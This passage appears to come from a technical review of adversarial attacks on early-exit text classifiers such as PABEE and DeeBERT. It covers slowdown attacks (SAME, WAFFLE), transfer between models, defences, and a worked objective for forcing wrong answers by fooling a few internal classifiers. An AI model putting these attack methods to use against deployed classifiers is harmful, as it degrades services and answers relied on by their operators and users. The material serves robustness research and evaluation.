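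WAFFLE's results are similar. With a patience of 6, PABEE's efficacy fell from 0.28 to 0.05 on MNLI and from 0.37 to 0.08 on SST-2.

The two papers report speed differently, but both measures convert approximately to the average number of layers per input. The table shows this average for PABEE on ALBERT-base. The SAME columns use the stricter setting and the word version, and the WAFFLE columns use the version built on TextFooler.

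| Task | SAME study: clean | TextFooler | SAME | WAFFLE study: clean | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 11.0 |
| MNLI | 6.5 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| QNLI | 6.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| MRPC | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| QQP | 4.7 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| CoLA | 7.4 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
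| RTE | 7.6 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 10.9 |

The clean models in the SAME study are faster because they used a lower patience, t, on most tasks. A speed-up of 2.67 is possible only if t is 3 or less. With lower patience, SAME could restore more skipped layers but had to flip more predictions to do so. It still added about five layers per input on SST-2 and MNLI. On SST-2, the share of inputs that needed at least 11 layers rose from zero to 53%.

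Ordinary TextFooler added one or two layers in most cases, far fewer than attacks designed to slow models down. Both papers describe attacks on accuracy as ineffective at slowing models down. This slightly understates their effect on patience-based exit, since TextFooler removed between 25% and 54% of PABEE's efficiency gain in the SAME study. When both exit rules used BERT, TextFooler removed a larger share of the gain from PABEE than from DeeBERT on seven of the eight test sets. This is probably because an altered text often gives the right label in some layers and a confident wrong one in others. A confidence rule can exit on either label, but a patience rule has to restart its count when the label changes.

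WAFFLE also depends heavily on the attack it is built on, and its uniformity score helps only when combined with a thorough search. The version built on A2T left PABEE with an efficacy of 0.18 on MNLI and 0.29 on SST-2. Ordinary TextFooler, which is not designed to slow the model, slowed it slightly more, to 0.17 and 0.26.

Attacks also slow larger models, though some keep a useful part of their speed-up. SAME removed 89% of the speed-up from 24-layer BERT-large models on SST-2 and MNLI. PABEE with ALBERT-large kept more of its speed-up on QQP, a set of paired questions. There it fell from 5.06× to 2.42×, which means the model still ran only about 10 of its 24 layers under attack.

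### Are complex exit rules more vulnerable?

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable to slowdown. They rank PastFuture as the most vulnerable, PABEE next and DeeBERT last. PastFuture combines the predictions already made with estimates of what later classifiers will predict. If they are right, a patience rule is more vulnerable to slowdown than a plain entropy rule.

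The main comparison cannot settle whether the exit rule is itself a weak point, because the models also differed in other ways. DeeBERT used BERT, while PABEE and PastFuture used ALBERT. PastFuture also started from an efficacy of about 0.50, compared with about 0.35 for DeeBERT, and a model that saves more computation to begin with can lose more of those savings. On the four tasks where all three have results, WAFFLE lowered efficacy by an average of 0.35 for PastFuture, 0.22 for DeeBERT and 0.21 for PABEE. As a share of the starting value, the losses were 69%, 63% and 68%, respectively.

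An appendix to the same paper contains a fairer test, with all three rules on BERT:

| Exit rule | RTE: efficacy before and after | Share lost | QQP: efficacy before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.32 to 0.11 | 66% | 0.32 to 0.18 | 44% |
| PABEE | 0.22 to 0.08 | 64% | 0.35 to 0.16 | 54% |
| PastFuture | 0.47 to 0.11 | 77% | 0.50 to 0.26 | 48% |

The ranking differs between the two tasks. PastFuture loses the most savings in absolute terms, but after the attack it still saves at least as much computation as the other two.

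SAME's overall figures, 85% for PABEE and 75% for DeeBERT, also make patience look worse, but the DeeBERT average includes models built on RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, which were much more resistant. With BERT as the backbone for both rules, SAME-Word removed 90% of the gain from the entropy rule and 86% from the patience rule. Chen and colleagues describe the two rules as equally vulnerable, which fits the evidence better than a ranking by complexity. Patience doesn't protect a model's speed from attack, but it doesn't clearly make the model easier to slow down either.

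### Slowing down a model the attacker cannot see

Both attacks work best with full access to the target model, which few real attackers have. A more realistic attacker would craft texts on a substitute model and hope they also slow the target. The two papers appear to disagree about how well this works.

Chen and colleagues report that adversarial texts transfer better between models with the same exit rule. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more. But when they took texts made to attack PABEE on BERT and used them against PABEE on ALBERT, efficacy barely changed on two tasks, falling from 0.22 to 0.21 on RTE and from 0.36 to 0.34 on QQP.

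The detailed results in the SAME paper mostly support the second view. They give the share of the victim's efficiency gain that the transferred texts remove. The rows below compare substitutes that match the victim only in exit rule with those that match it only in backbone. Each cell gives the result for SAME-Char, then SAME-Word.

| Victim | Substitute | What they share | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
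| PABEE on BERT | PABEE on ALBERT | exit rule | 17%, 23% | 29%, 30% |
| PABEE on BERT | DeeBERT | backbone | 32%, 39% | 28%, 34% |
| DeeBERT | DeeBERT method on RoBERTa | exit rule | 36%, 18% | 38%, 30% |
| DeeBERT | PABEE on BERT | backbone | 50%, 28% | 55%, 45% |

Sharing the backbone does better in seven of the eight comparisons. This makes sense if the backbone's hidden states determine which words confuse the classifiers.

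Transfer from BERT to ALBERT was also stronger on four other tasks than on RTE and QQP. Coalson and colleagues' full results show clear slowdowns on all four, with ALBERT's efficacy falling from 0.28 to 0.16 on MNLI, from 0.32 to 0.22 on both MRPC and QNLI, and from 0.36 to 0.28 on SST-2.

WAFFLE's contribution to this effect is less clear. Ordinary TextFooler, applied directly to PABEE on ALBERT, lowered its efficacy to 0.17, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.26 on the same four tasks. The transferred texts therefore slowed ALBERT about as much as rewordings that were not designed to slow it. They may have worked because clumsy text disrupts any patience-based model, with WAFFLE's specific design contributing little after the transfer to another backbone.

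Attacks transfer better when the attacker knows both the backbone and the exit rule. Texts crafted on one BERT-based PABEE model lowered the efficacy of a separately trained one from 0.22 to 0.14 on RTE and from 0.35 to 0.26 on QQP. They lowered the efficacy of the model they were crafted on to 0.08 and 0.16, respectively.

The simplest attack needs no substitute. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words at the start of SST-2 sentences. The word "unable" caused the largest slowdown, cutting efficacy by 9% when added once and by 18% when added three times in a row. An attacker could find such a word by measuring response times, although the effect is modest.

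### What a slowdown costs

Running time rises roughly in line with the number of layers used. On MRPC, WAFFLE lowered DeeBERT's efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10, which implies 38% more layers, and the running time for the whole set also rose by 38%, from 7.8 to 10.7 seconds. On the other four tasks that Coalson and colleagues timed, it rose by 21% to 28%.

Unlike some other attacks on computation, these have a fixed limit, because the model can never run more layers than it has. For a 12-layer PABEE model with a patience of 6, an attacker can multiply the number of layers run for one input by at most 1.71, which is the maximum speed-up from early exit. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites an attack that increased the energy use and delay of language models by about 30 times, mainly by making them process and generate more tokens.

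The attack also takes more computing time than it wastes for the victim. One SAME experiment on BERT-base took about 1.5 hours on a graphics processor for roughly 1,000 texts or fewer, or at least five seconds per text. The MRPC slowdown above wasted about three seconds over an entire dataset. Hong and colleagues raised the same objection to their own attack, which was one reason they looked for a single change that would slow many images. Their reusable version was much weaker, lowering efficacy by 3% to 21% of its normal value.

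These limits make the attacks a poor way to overwhelm a service that has enough hardware to run the full model on every input. The attacks are more serious for a service that relies on the average saving. Gu and colleagues argue that the harm from extra computation depends on the surrounding system, including how much spare time it has and whether delayed requests pile up. A service with capacity for only 7 or 8 layers per text could fall behind if many texts needed 12, so the speed-up on clean text is a poor guide to how much hardware it needs.

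### Training against slowdown

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. It partly protected image networks against DeepSloth. Hong and colleagues raised VGG-16's efficacy under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 89% to about 72%. Most of the defended networks also became slower on clean images.

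When Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE on texts from A2T or from their own attack, its efficacy at a patience of 6 was 0.04 on RTE and SST-2, with or without an attack. The model already ran about 11.5 of its 12 layers on clean text, so an attacker had almost no savings left to remove.

Even with the patience lowered to 2, the efficacy on SST-2 was only 0.05 to 0.08. Ordinary uncertainty does not easily explain this, because if the classifiers had guessed at random between the two labels, a model with a patience of 2 would have stopped after 6.4 layers on average, and these models ran about 11. Neighbouring classifiers seem to have disagreed systematically, whatever the input. The training procedure may have taught the final classifier properly and left the earlier ones nearly useless. The paper does not report the accuracy of each internal classifier, so the experiment is weak evidence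 that adversarial training in general must stop early exit from working.

One defended model failed in the opposite way. After training on WAFFLE's texts, and with a patience of 2, it had a high efficacy of 0.65 on RTE that no attack reduced. Its accuracy was 53% before and after every attack, on a task with only two labels. A model that gave every input the same answer would behave like this, because its classifiers would always agree.

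Chen and colleagues obtained better results by retraining models on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. For PABEE on ALBERT, the speed-ups under SAME were:

| | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no attack | 3.45 | 1.85 |
| Under SAME, no adversarial training | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Under SAME, trained on TextFooler texts | 2.30 | 1.37 |
| Under SAME, trained on texts from PWWS, another synonym attack | 1.87 | 1.41 |
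| Under SAME, trained on SAME texts | 3.20 | 1.34 |

Training on SAME's own texts restored 88% of the lost speed on MRPC but only 22% on RTE. Both groups used ALBERT and tested RTE, and neither found a good defence on that task.

The MRPC figure would be impressive if the retrained model were as accurate as before, but Chen and colleagues don't report its accuracy. They also adjusted each retrained model's patience so that its speed on clean inputs matched the original model's. If the retrained classifiers agreed less often, matching that speed would require a lower patience, which could reduce accuracy. A model can easily stay fast under attack by giving bad answers, as the broken RTE model shows.

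Gu and colleagues report accuracy figures for a later defence, which are missing for SAME's. Their method fine-tunes multi-exit BERT on texts in which about 20% of the words are randomly swapped or replaced by synonyms, so it needs no attack to generate the training data. Under SlowBERT, another slowdown attack, this training moved the average exit from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on clean text. However, it also lowered accuracy on clean text by 8 to 18 percentage points. Few users of early exit would accept that loss, given that Chen and colleagues treated a performance loss of 4% as their looser setting.

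### Cleaning the input and limiting the work

Another approach is to repair the text before the model reads it. WAFFLE's rewordings are often ungrammatical. For example, it changed "I'll work on it if I can" to "I'll task on it if me can", which moved PABEE's exit from layer 7 to layer 12. Of 100 successful texts from QQP, 84 had a subject-verb mismatch. Coalson and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to fix 50 altered texts from each of two tasks.

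After the texts were repaired, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5 on MNLI and from 9.6 to 7.1 on QQP, and accuracy recovered. These models used PastFuture, so it's only a reasonable guess that PABEE would benefit in the same way.

Grammarly, a dedicated grammar checker, made almost no difference to either exit depth, which casts doubt on grammar as the main cause of the slowdown. So does the fact that TextFooler's ordinary rewordings contain many of the same mismatches but slow the models far less. ChatGPT may have helped by restoring more natural wording as well as correcting the errors.

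Coalson and colleagues say that the countermeasures they tried take longer than the undefended model's average inference, which defeats the purpose of exiting early. Using a large language model to clean inputs so that a small model can skip four layers makes sense only if the inputs already need cleaning for another reason.

Cleaning may also fail once the attacker expects it. For image models, Gu and colleagues describe a lightweight filter, based on the compression that cameras already perform, that restored early exits under DeepSloth. But they also report a later test on a system that, like Hong and colleagues' device, sends uncertain inputs to the cloud. In that test, attacks designed to counter the defence beat all twelve simple filters tried and forced at least 99.8% of inputs through the path that uses more computation. Coalson and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew that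 ChatGPT would rewrite the text.

A fixed limit on computation does not require recognising an attack. Gu and colleagues favour such limits in general because no choice of input can get around them, though they also restrict legitimate inputs that need more work. A PABEE model could, for instance, answer at layer 9 if it had not already exited. An attacker could then add at most two layers to an input that would have exited at layer 7, but the model would lose whatever accuracy the last three layers contribute on difficult texts. This limit would be simple to test on the existing attacks. Hong and colleagues instead suggest leaving the model unchanged and flagging users whose inputs miss the early exits unusually often.

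The exit rule can compromise privacy as well as accuracy and speed. Response time reveals roughly where an input exited, and *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) shows that an attacker who manipulates the exits can use this to learn about private inputs. The paper tests two remedies: exiting only with a certain probability once the confidence threshold is met, and adding random amounts of useless computation. Both reduce the leak but lose some of the speed gained from early exit.

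## Does the accuracy gain survive an attacker who targets the exit rule?

A slowdown attack on PABEE can also remove its protection against wrong answers. If the internal classifiers' predictions keep differing, the model uses only the last classifier's prediction, so an attacker who wants errors could first prevent agreement and then fool that one classifier.

The analysis in the 2020 paper already points to this weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that PABEE can be more accurate than ordinary inference on clean text, but the proof considers only inputs that exit early. For all other inputs, they note, PABEE does not change the chance of an error. They also say that a very high patience removes the benefit of the ensemble. An attacker can remove that benefit at a normal patience by making the classifiers disagree.

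### How few classifiers an attacker has to fool

With 12 layers and a patience of 6, an attacker may need to fool only two of PABEE's classifiers. Here the correct label is A, and only the classifiers at layers 6 and 12 are wrong:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | A | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | B |
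| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The counter never reaches 6, so the last classifier decides and the model answers B, even though ten of its twelve classifiers were right.

An error at layer 5 or 7 would have the same effect as the one at layer 6. Only five runs of seven consecutive classifiers can trigger an exit before layer 12 (layers 1–7, 2–8, 3–9, 4–10 and 5–11), and all five include layers 5, 6 and 7. One wrong label at any of these layers therefore rules out a correct early exit. If the only early error is at layer 4, the model still exits correctly at layer 11. An error at layer 8 has no effect if the first seven classifiers are correct, because the model has already exited at layer 7.

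Lowering the patience helps only a little. A wrong early exit takes t + 1 wrong classifiers. In a model with n layers, a wrong answer from the last classifier takes at least ⌊(n − 1)/(t + 1)⌋ + 1, counting the last classifier itself. For 12 layers, this gives:

| Patience (t) | Wrong classifiers for a wrong early exit | Wrong classifiers for a wrong answer at layer 12 | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|---|
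| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

At any patience setting, the attacker needs to fool at most three of the twelve classifiers. The attacker would have to fool at least six to defeat a majority vote among all twelve, but only one to defeat an ordinary transformer, which has a single classifier.

These counts come from the counter's formula, not from an experiment, and they don't measure how hard each pattern is to produce. An attacker changes words and cannot flip each layer's prediction separately. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so a rewording that fools layer 6 will probably affect its neighbours too. Still, the counts weaken the argument that an attacker has to fool many classifiers at once. With a patience of 6, the attacker has to do that only to make the model stop early.

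### Accuracy when the attack breaks agreement

The closest thing to a test of this weakness comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured accuracy as well as speed under SAME, their slowdown attack. They also built a variant, SAME+, that rewards wrong answers. When it chooses among altered texts x′, it favours those with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{Exit}(x') + \sigma \cdot \mathbb{1}[F(x') \neq y], \qquad \sigma = 0.5$$

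Exit(x′) is the layer at which the model stops, and the second term adds 0.5 if the model's answer F(x′) differs from the correct label y. Since each extra layer adds 1, SAME+ always ranks a text that exits later above one that exits earlier, and the error term only affects the ranking of texts that exit at the same layer.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of DeeBERT (the entropy rule) and PABEE, both using BERT as the backbone.

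| Attack | SST-2: DeeBERT | SST-2: PABEE | MNLI-mismatched: DeeBERT | MNLI-mismatched: PABEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| SAME-Word | 63.5 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| SAME-Char | 71.2 | 73.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| SAME-Word+ | 24.1 | 20.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| SAME-Char+ | 40.4 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 16.2 |

Even without any reward for errors, SAME-Word lowered PABEE's accuracy by 24 to 27 points. Adding the reward cost the two models another 46 points on average with word changes and 37 with character changes, with almost no loss of slowdown. (The paper's text gives 42 for word changes, but its table works out at 46.)

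Patience gave little or no advantage over the entropy rule. In the 2020 TextFooler test on MNLI-mismatched, PABEE led the confidence-based model by 11.8 points. In this test, on the same dataset, it ranged from 5.4 points ahead to 3.0 behind. Each test used roughly 900 to 1,000 texts, so chance could shift a gap by a couple of points. Attacking the exit rule doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, because the backbone and the attack also differ from those of 2020, and DeeBERT's classifiers were trained differently from PABEE's.

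Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue convincingly that PABEE's robustness comes from agreement among its classifiers, and that SAME makes agreement hard to reach, so the last classifier handles a large share of the inputs. The measured speeds fit this explanation. Under SAME-Word+, PABEE's speed-up fell to 1.05 on SST-2 and 1.00 on MNLI-mismatched, and DeeBERT's fell to 1.10 and 1.01. Both models were running nearly all their layers on nearly every text, so the exit rule had almost no influence, and the experiment mostly compared the final classifiers of two fine-tuned BERT models.

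By the same reasoning, PABEE under SAME+ should be about as accurate as an ordinary BERT under an equally strong attack. The paper's comparison doesn't include an ordinary BERT, so it can't confirm this. The results show that patience loses most of its lead over another exit rule, but not whether patience is still better than having no exits.

### TextFooler against other multi-exit models

Coalson and colleagues, who built the slowdown attack WAFFLE, also ran unmodified TextFooler on three multi-exit models. Each cell shows percent accuracy before and after the attack.

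| Task | DeeBERT on BERT | PABEE on ALBERT | PastFuture on ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63 → 48 | 79 → 34 | 74 → 41 |
| MNLI | no result | 83 → 25 | 86 → 42 |
| MRPC | 82 → 75 | 87 → 37 | 88 → 36 |
| QNLI | 88 → 78 | 91 → 33 | 92 → 52 |
| QQP | 92 → 67 | 92 → 31 | 92 → 50 |
| CoLA | 79 → 57 | 82 → 5 | no result |

DeeBERT, which uses the confidence rule, kept the most accuracy under attack on every task where it has a result. On QNLI it lost 10 points, compared with 58 for PABEE, which uses the patience rule. This reverses the 2020 ranking, in which the patience rule beat the confidence rule on every dataset.

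The DeeBERT column is hard to interpret, though, because it differs from the PABEE column in backbone as well as exit rule, and its figures look too high. TextFooler cut ordinary BERT's accuracy to below 10% on other tasks, and an entropy threshold is unlikely to explain why DeeBERT kept 78% on QNLI. More likely, the attack's search worked badly on this model.

PastFuture is a better comparison because it shares PABEE's backbone. It kept 7 to 19 points more accuracy than PABEE on four of the five tasks and scored one point lower on MRPC. The comparison is still confounded because the models were trained separately and PastFuture's threshold allowed earlier exits. Under A2T, the white-box synonym attack, PastFuture led by at most 7 points, and PABEE led by 5 on MRPC. PastFuture's overall lead suggests that waiting for consecutive agreement is not an especially robust way to combine classifiers'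 predictions, but it isn't evidence against ensembles, since PastFuture also combines predictions from several classifiers.

An appendix to the same paper tests all three exit rules under WAFFLE with the same backbone, BERT. Before the attack, the models' accuracies were within a point of each other. On RTE, accuracy under attack was 55% for DeeBERT, 52% for PastFuture and 49% for PABEE. On QQP, the figures were 76%, 72% and 69%.

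WAFFLE is not a strong test of accuracy, because it tries to make the classifiers unsure rather than wrong. On MNLI, PABEE on ALBERT had 38% accuracy under WAFFLE and 25% under TextFooler. But WAFFLE does stop the classifiers from agreeing, and PABEE was then no more accurate than the entropy rule.

### Was TextFooler's search misled?

Another possible explanation for PABEE's good result in 2020 is that the exits disrupted TextFooler's search for damaging rewordings without making those rewordings any rarer. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

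TextFooler ranks each word by how far the correct label's score falls when it deletes that word, but in PABEE a deletion can also change which classifier produces the score. Suppose a film review exits at layer 7, where the correct label scores 0.90.

- Deleting "dull" lowers the score at layer 7 to 0.80 and at layer 12 from 0.99 to 0.93. It also flips the label at layer 6, so the model runs to the end and returns 0.93. TextFooler sees the score rise by 0.03 and concludes that "dull" is unimportant.
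- Deleting "film" lowers the score at layer 7 to 0.88 and changes nothing else. TextFooler sees a drop of 0.02 and ranks "film" above "dull".

The search ranks the more important word lower because removing it disrupts the model. The same problem can affect the next stage, when TextFooler compares candidate replacements by their scores.

Poor word ranking can make an attack much weaker. On SNLI, BERT kept 55 points more accuracy when TextFooler chose words at random instead of by importance. PABEE's lead over ALBERT on the same dataset was 14 points, so even a partly inaccurate ranking could account for it.

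Misleading scores have produced an improvement of this size in another model. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only how confident a text classifier was. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature makes the probabilities more extreme if the temperature is below 1. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model gives the same answer to every text, and the same rewordings can fool it.

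One model's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on a set of film reviews. The model's confidence was close to 100% on almost every input, which gave the attack little information about which changes were helping. Attackers can largely undo the effect by rescaling the probabilities to a normal range. Raina and colleagues call the gain an "illusion of robustness". Computer-vision researchers call the broader problem gradient masking, in which a defence hides the information that an attack's search relies on, but the adversarial inputs still exist.

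The size of the illusory gain depended on the attack. Accuracy rose from 20% to 66% under DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, but only from 31% to 38% under BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words. A gain measured with one attack, as in the 2020 paper, may therefore reflect the choice of attack more than the model's robustness.

PABEE's scores would mislead an attack for a different reason, and a single temperature would not correct them. The study shows that a threefold gain under TextFooler can be spurious, but it does not show that PABEE's gain was spurious.

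Coalson and colleagues' adversarially trained PABEE models, which hardly ever exit early, can serve as a rough stand-in for PABEE without exits.

| PABEE model | RTE: efficacy | RTE: accuracy under TextFooler | SST-2: efficacy | SST-2: accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training, t = 6 | 0.24 | 34% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Trained on A2T texts, t = 2 | 0.13 | 24% | 0.08 | 10% |
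| Trained on A2T texts, t = 6 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.04 | 5% |

Models that used their exits less also kept less accuracy. Those in the bottom row did about as badly as ordinary ALBERT in 2020, which kept between 5.5% and 9.8%. Adversarial training normally makes a model more robust, but these models were less robust than the one trained without it.

This is some evidence that early exits raise accuracy under TextFooler, which supports part of Zhou and colleagues' claim, but it does not show why. The exits could be misleading the attack's search, or agreement between the internal classifiers could actually be protecting the model. The training also changed the models' weights, which could explain the pattern on its own.

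Attacks crafted on other models can also show whether a direct attack was weak. Altered texts usually do less harm to a new model than to the one they were made for, so if they do more harm than a direct attack, the direct attack probably missed stronger alterations. On MNLI, texts that WAFFLE made to slow down a BERT-based PABEE model cut the accuracy of an ALBERT-based one to 22%, slightly lower than the 25% that TextFooler reached by attacking such a model directly.

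On the other six tasks, accuracy on the transferred texts was 47% to 81%, far above the 5% to 37% under TextFooler. The MNLI result may be due to damaged sentences. For example, WAFFLE changed one sentence from "I'll make him straight" to "I'll implement him consecutive", which makes the correct label hard to determine.

Shallow-Deep, the confidence-based model in the 2020 test, provides the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that misleading scores are the main cause of PABEE's gain. Like PABEE's, its answers come from different classifiers on different queries. An internal classifier can also answer only when its confidence is above the threshold, so the attacker sees a narrow range of scores until the label flips. Under the hypothesis, Shallow-Deep should have gained a lot too, but it gained only 3.7 to 5.9 points, though its weak early classifiers may have cancelled out some of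 the benefit. Misleading scores therefore probably explain at most part of PABEE's advantage, unless patience makes the scores much more misleading to TextFooler than a confidence threshold does.

### What a fair test would require

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which sets out what they can know and do. TextFooler predates PABEE, so it is not an adaptive attack on PABEE.

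Testing a defence against an adaptive attack is not always enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, mostly for image models. The designers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen, usually with simpler attacks, and found that most gave no extra robustness.

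One of the thirteen was an ensemble method by Pang and colleagues that trains its members to make diverse predictions. Zhou and colleagues cite that method when they compare PABEE's robustness to the known benefits of ensembles. Its failure weakens the support for that comparison but doesn't show that PABEE fails too.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the few components that a defence depends on, and choosing a consistent objective, meaning one where a better score always brings the attack closer to success. These lessons apply directly to PABEE. TextFooler's objective is not consistent on PABEE. In the film review example, deleting "dull" worsened the attacker's score but brought the model closer to an error.

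A consistent objective follows from the two-classifier pattern. Let mᵢ be the correct label's score at classifier i minus the highest score of any other label, so that mᵢ is negative when classifier i is wrong. For 12 layers and a patience of 6, an attacker could look for an altered text x′ that minimises

$$\max\big(m_{12}(x'),\ \min(m_5(x'),\, m_6(x'),\, m_7(x'))\big)$$

When this value is negative, the last classifier and at least one of those at layers 5, 6 and 7 are wrong, which guarantees a wrong answer. An attack on an ordinary transformer would minimise m₁₂ alone. PABEE adds only one condition for this attack to meet, so it helps only when the attacker can fool the last classifier but cannot fool any of the three middle ones with the same text.

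SAME+ only partly meets the standard. It targets agreement between classifiers, but it prioritises making the model run more layers over causing errors. If a text made the first seven classifiers agree on the wrong label, an attacker who wants errors would have fully succeeded, but SAME+ would discard that text in favour of one that exits later. PABEE's accuracies of 20.1% and 4.6% under SAME-Word+ are therefore upper limits on its accuracy against a better attack with the same access and the same freedom to change words.

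The results would also need two baselines. Comparing PABEE with an ordinary fine-tuned ALBERT would show whether it still has any advantage, and comparing it with the same weights at a patience of 11 would show how much of that advantage comes from the exits. If the strongest attacks on each version of PABEE reduced accuracy by the same amount, the agreement rule would not be adding any robustness.

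A researcher could test the misled-search hypothesis with the same pair of models and no new attack. They could run TextFooler on the patience-11 model, where every score comes from one classifier, and then give the altered texts to the patience-6 model. If these texts fooled the patience-6 model more often than TextFooler's direct attack did, the exits must have kept the search from finding some of that model's weaknesses. If they fooled it less often, the result would be less informative, since some texts may fool only the model they were made for.

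A fair test should also combine several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the attack that does best on it, so a text counts as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each leave a model with 20% accuracy, its accuracy against the two combined could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

No later paper appears to have tested PABEE's accuracy against an attacker who targets the exit rule. SAME+ comes closest, but accuracy was a secondary goal of its design.

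### What the defence can still claim

Zhou and colleagues reported robustness to a black-box attack, whereas SAME+ uses the model's gradients. Chen and colleagues list this need for white-box access as a limitation. Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model its developers claimed it could withstand. By that standard, SAME+ does not refute the 2020 result, because it gives the attacker more access than the original test did.

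A black-box attacker can also adapt. Someone who knows or suspects that a service uses patience-based exit could time its responses to estimate where each text exits, then compare scores only between texts that exit at the same layer. They could also train their own ALBERT without exits, craft altered texts on it and try those on the service. Both approaches take more effort than running TextFooler. The published tests of PABEE's accuracy include neither, so it is still an open question whether the gain holds against black-box attackers who adapt.

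The character-level results also favour PABEE, which beat DeeBERT in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. These may be the fairer half of the SAME experiments, because a misspelling rarely changes the correct answer, while SAME's word replacements don't have to be synonyms, so they might sometimes change it. The leads are small, but they come from BERT, the backbone where PABEE had already done less well on clean text.

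Protection against attackers who don't adapt also has some value. Many people who try to fool a classifier will use a public tool such as TextFooler without modifying it, and PABEE resisted it better than ordinary ALBERT did. Even if part of that gain came from early exit misleading the tool's search, those attacks still failed. The benefit would last only until attackers tried something else, and trying a second public attack takes little effort. Someone who already uses PABEE for its speed gets the extra resistance without further work, but it is a weak reason to choose PABEE for a system that people have a strong motive to attack.

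## Do the internal classifiers fail independently?

Agreement between internal classifiers protects a model only if an altered text that fools one classifier often fails to fool its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues' proof that PABEE improves accuracy makes a stronger assumption: the classifiers' errors are independent, so a mistake at one layer does not make a mistake at the next more likely. Published results contradict that assumption even on clean text. In image networks, attacks on one exit partly transfer to the others, and they transfer most between neighbouring exits, whose agreement patience relies on.

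### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhou and colleagues consider a task with two labels. There are n internal classifiers, each wrong with the same probability q, and a final classifier that is wrong with probability p. An ordinary model without internal classifiers is also wrong with probability p. Theorem 1 states that PABEE with patience t is more accurate than the ordinary model whenever

$$n-t<\left(\frac{1}{2q}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)-p$$

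In the paper's example, n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, so each internal classifier makes twice as many errors as the final one. The condition fails at a patience of t = 3, where the left side is 9 and the right side is about 7.7. It holds at t = 4, where the two sides are 8 and 19.4, and at every higher patience.

PABEE gives the same answer as the full model for texts that reach the last layer, so it is more accurate overall if the share of wrong answers among early exits is below p.

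To bound that share, Zhou and colleagues first find a minimum for the number of early exits. The first t + 1 classifiers all agree with probability qᵗ⁺¹ + (1 − q)ᵗ⁺¹. This is lowest when q = 0.5, where it equals (1/2)ᵗ, so at least that fraction of texts exits early. They then find a maximum for the number of wrong exits. A run of t + 1 wrong labels can start at layer 1, with probability qᵗ⁺¹, or at one of n − t − 1 later layers, each with probability (1 − q)qᵗ⁺¹ because the classifier just before the run must have been right. PABEE therefore wins if

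$$q^{t+1}+(n-t-1)(1-q)\,q^{t+1}<p\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t}$$

Rearranging this gives the theorem, up to a small term. The paper's appendix states the condition slightly differently, with (1/2q)ᵗ⁺¹p − q on the right-hand side at the start and (1/2q)ᵗ(p/q) − q at the end. The differences matter little, because each version is strict enough to guarantee the result under the proof's assumptions, and each gives t ≥ 4 in the example.

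### How much the proof depends on independence

The proof multiplies the classifiers' error rates together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. If seven classifiers each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all seven are wrong is 0.2⁷, or 0.0000128. If their errors are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.2, which is 15,625 times as high.

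Even partial correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 10% of texts are hard and that each classifier gets 90% of them wrong. If its overall error rate is 20%, it gets about 12% of the other texts wrong. Even if the errors are independent within each group, all seven classifiers are wrong on 4.8% of texts, about 3,700 times as often as under full independence.

The proof also relies on independence when it compares the error rate of early exits with p, the final classifier's error rate on all texts. Texts that exit early are presumably easier than average, so the final classifier would make fewer errors on them. To be more accurate than the final classifier on these texts, PABEE therefore needs a lower error rate than the theorem assumes.

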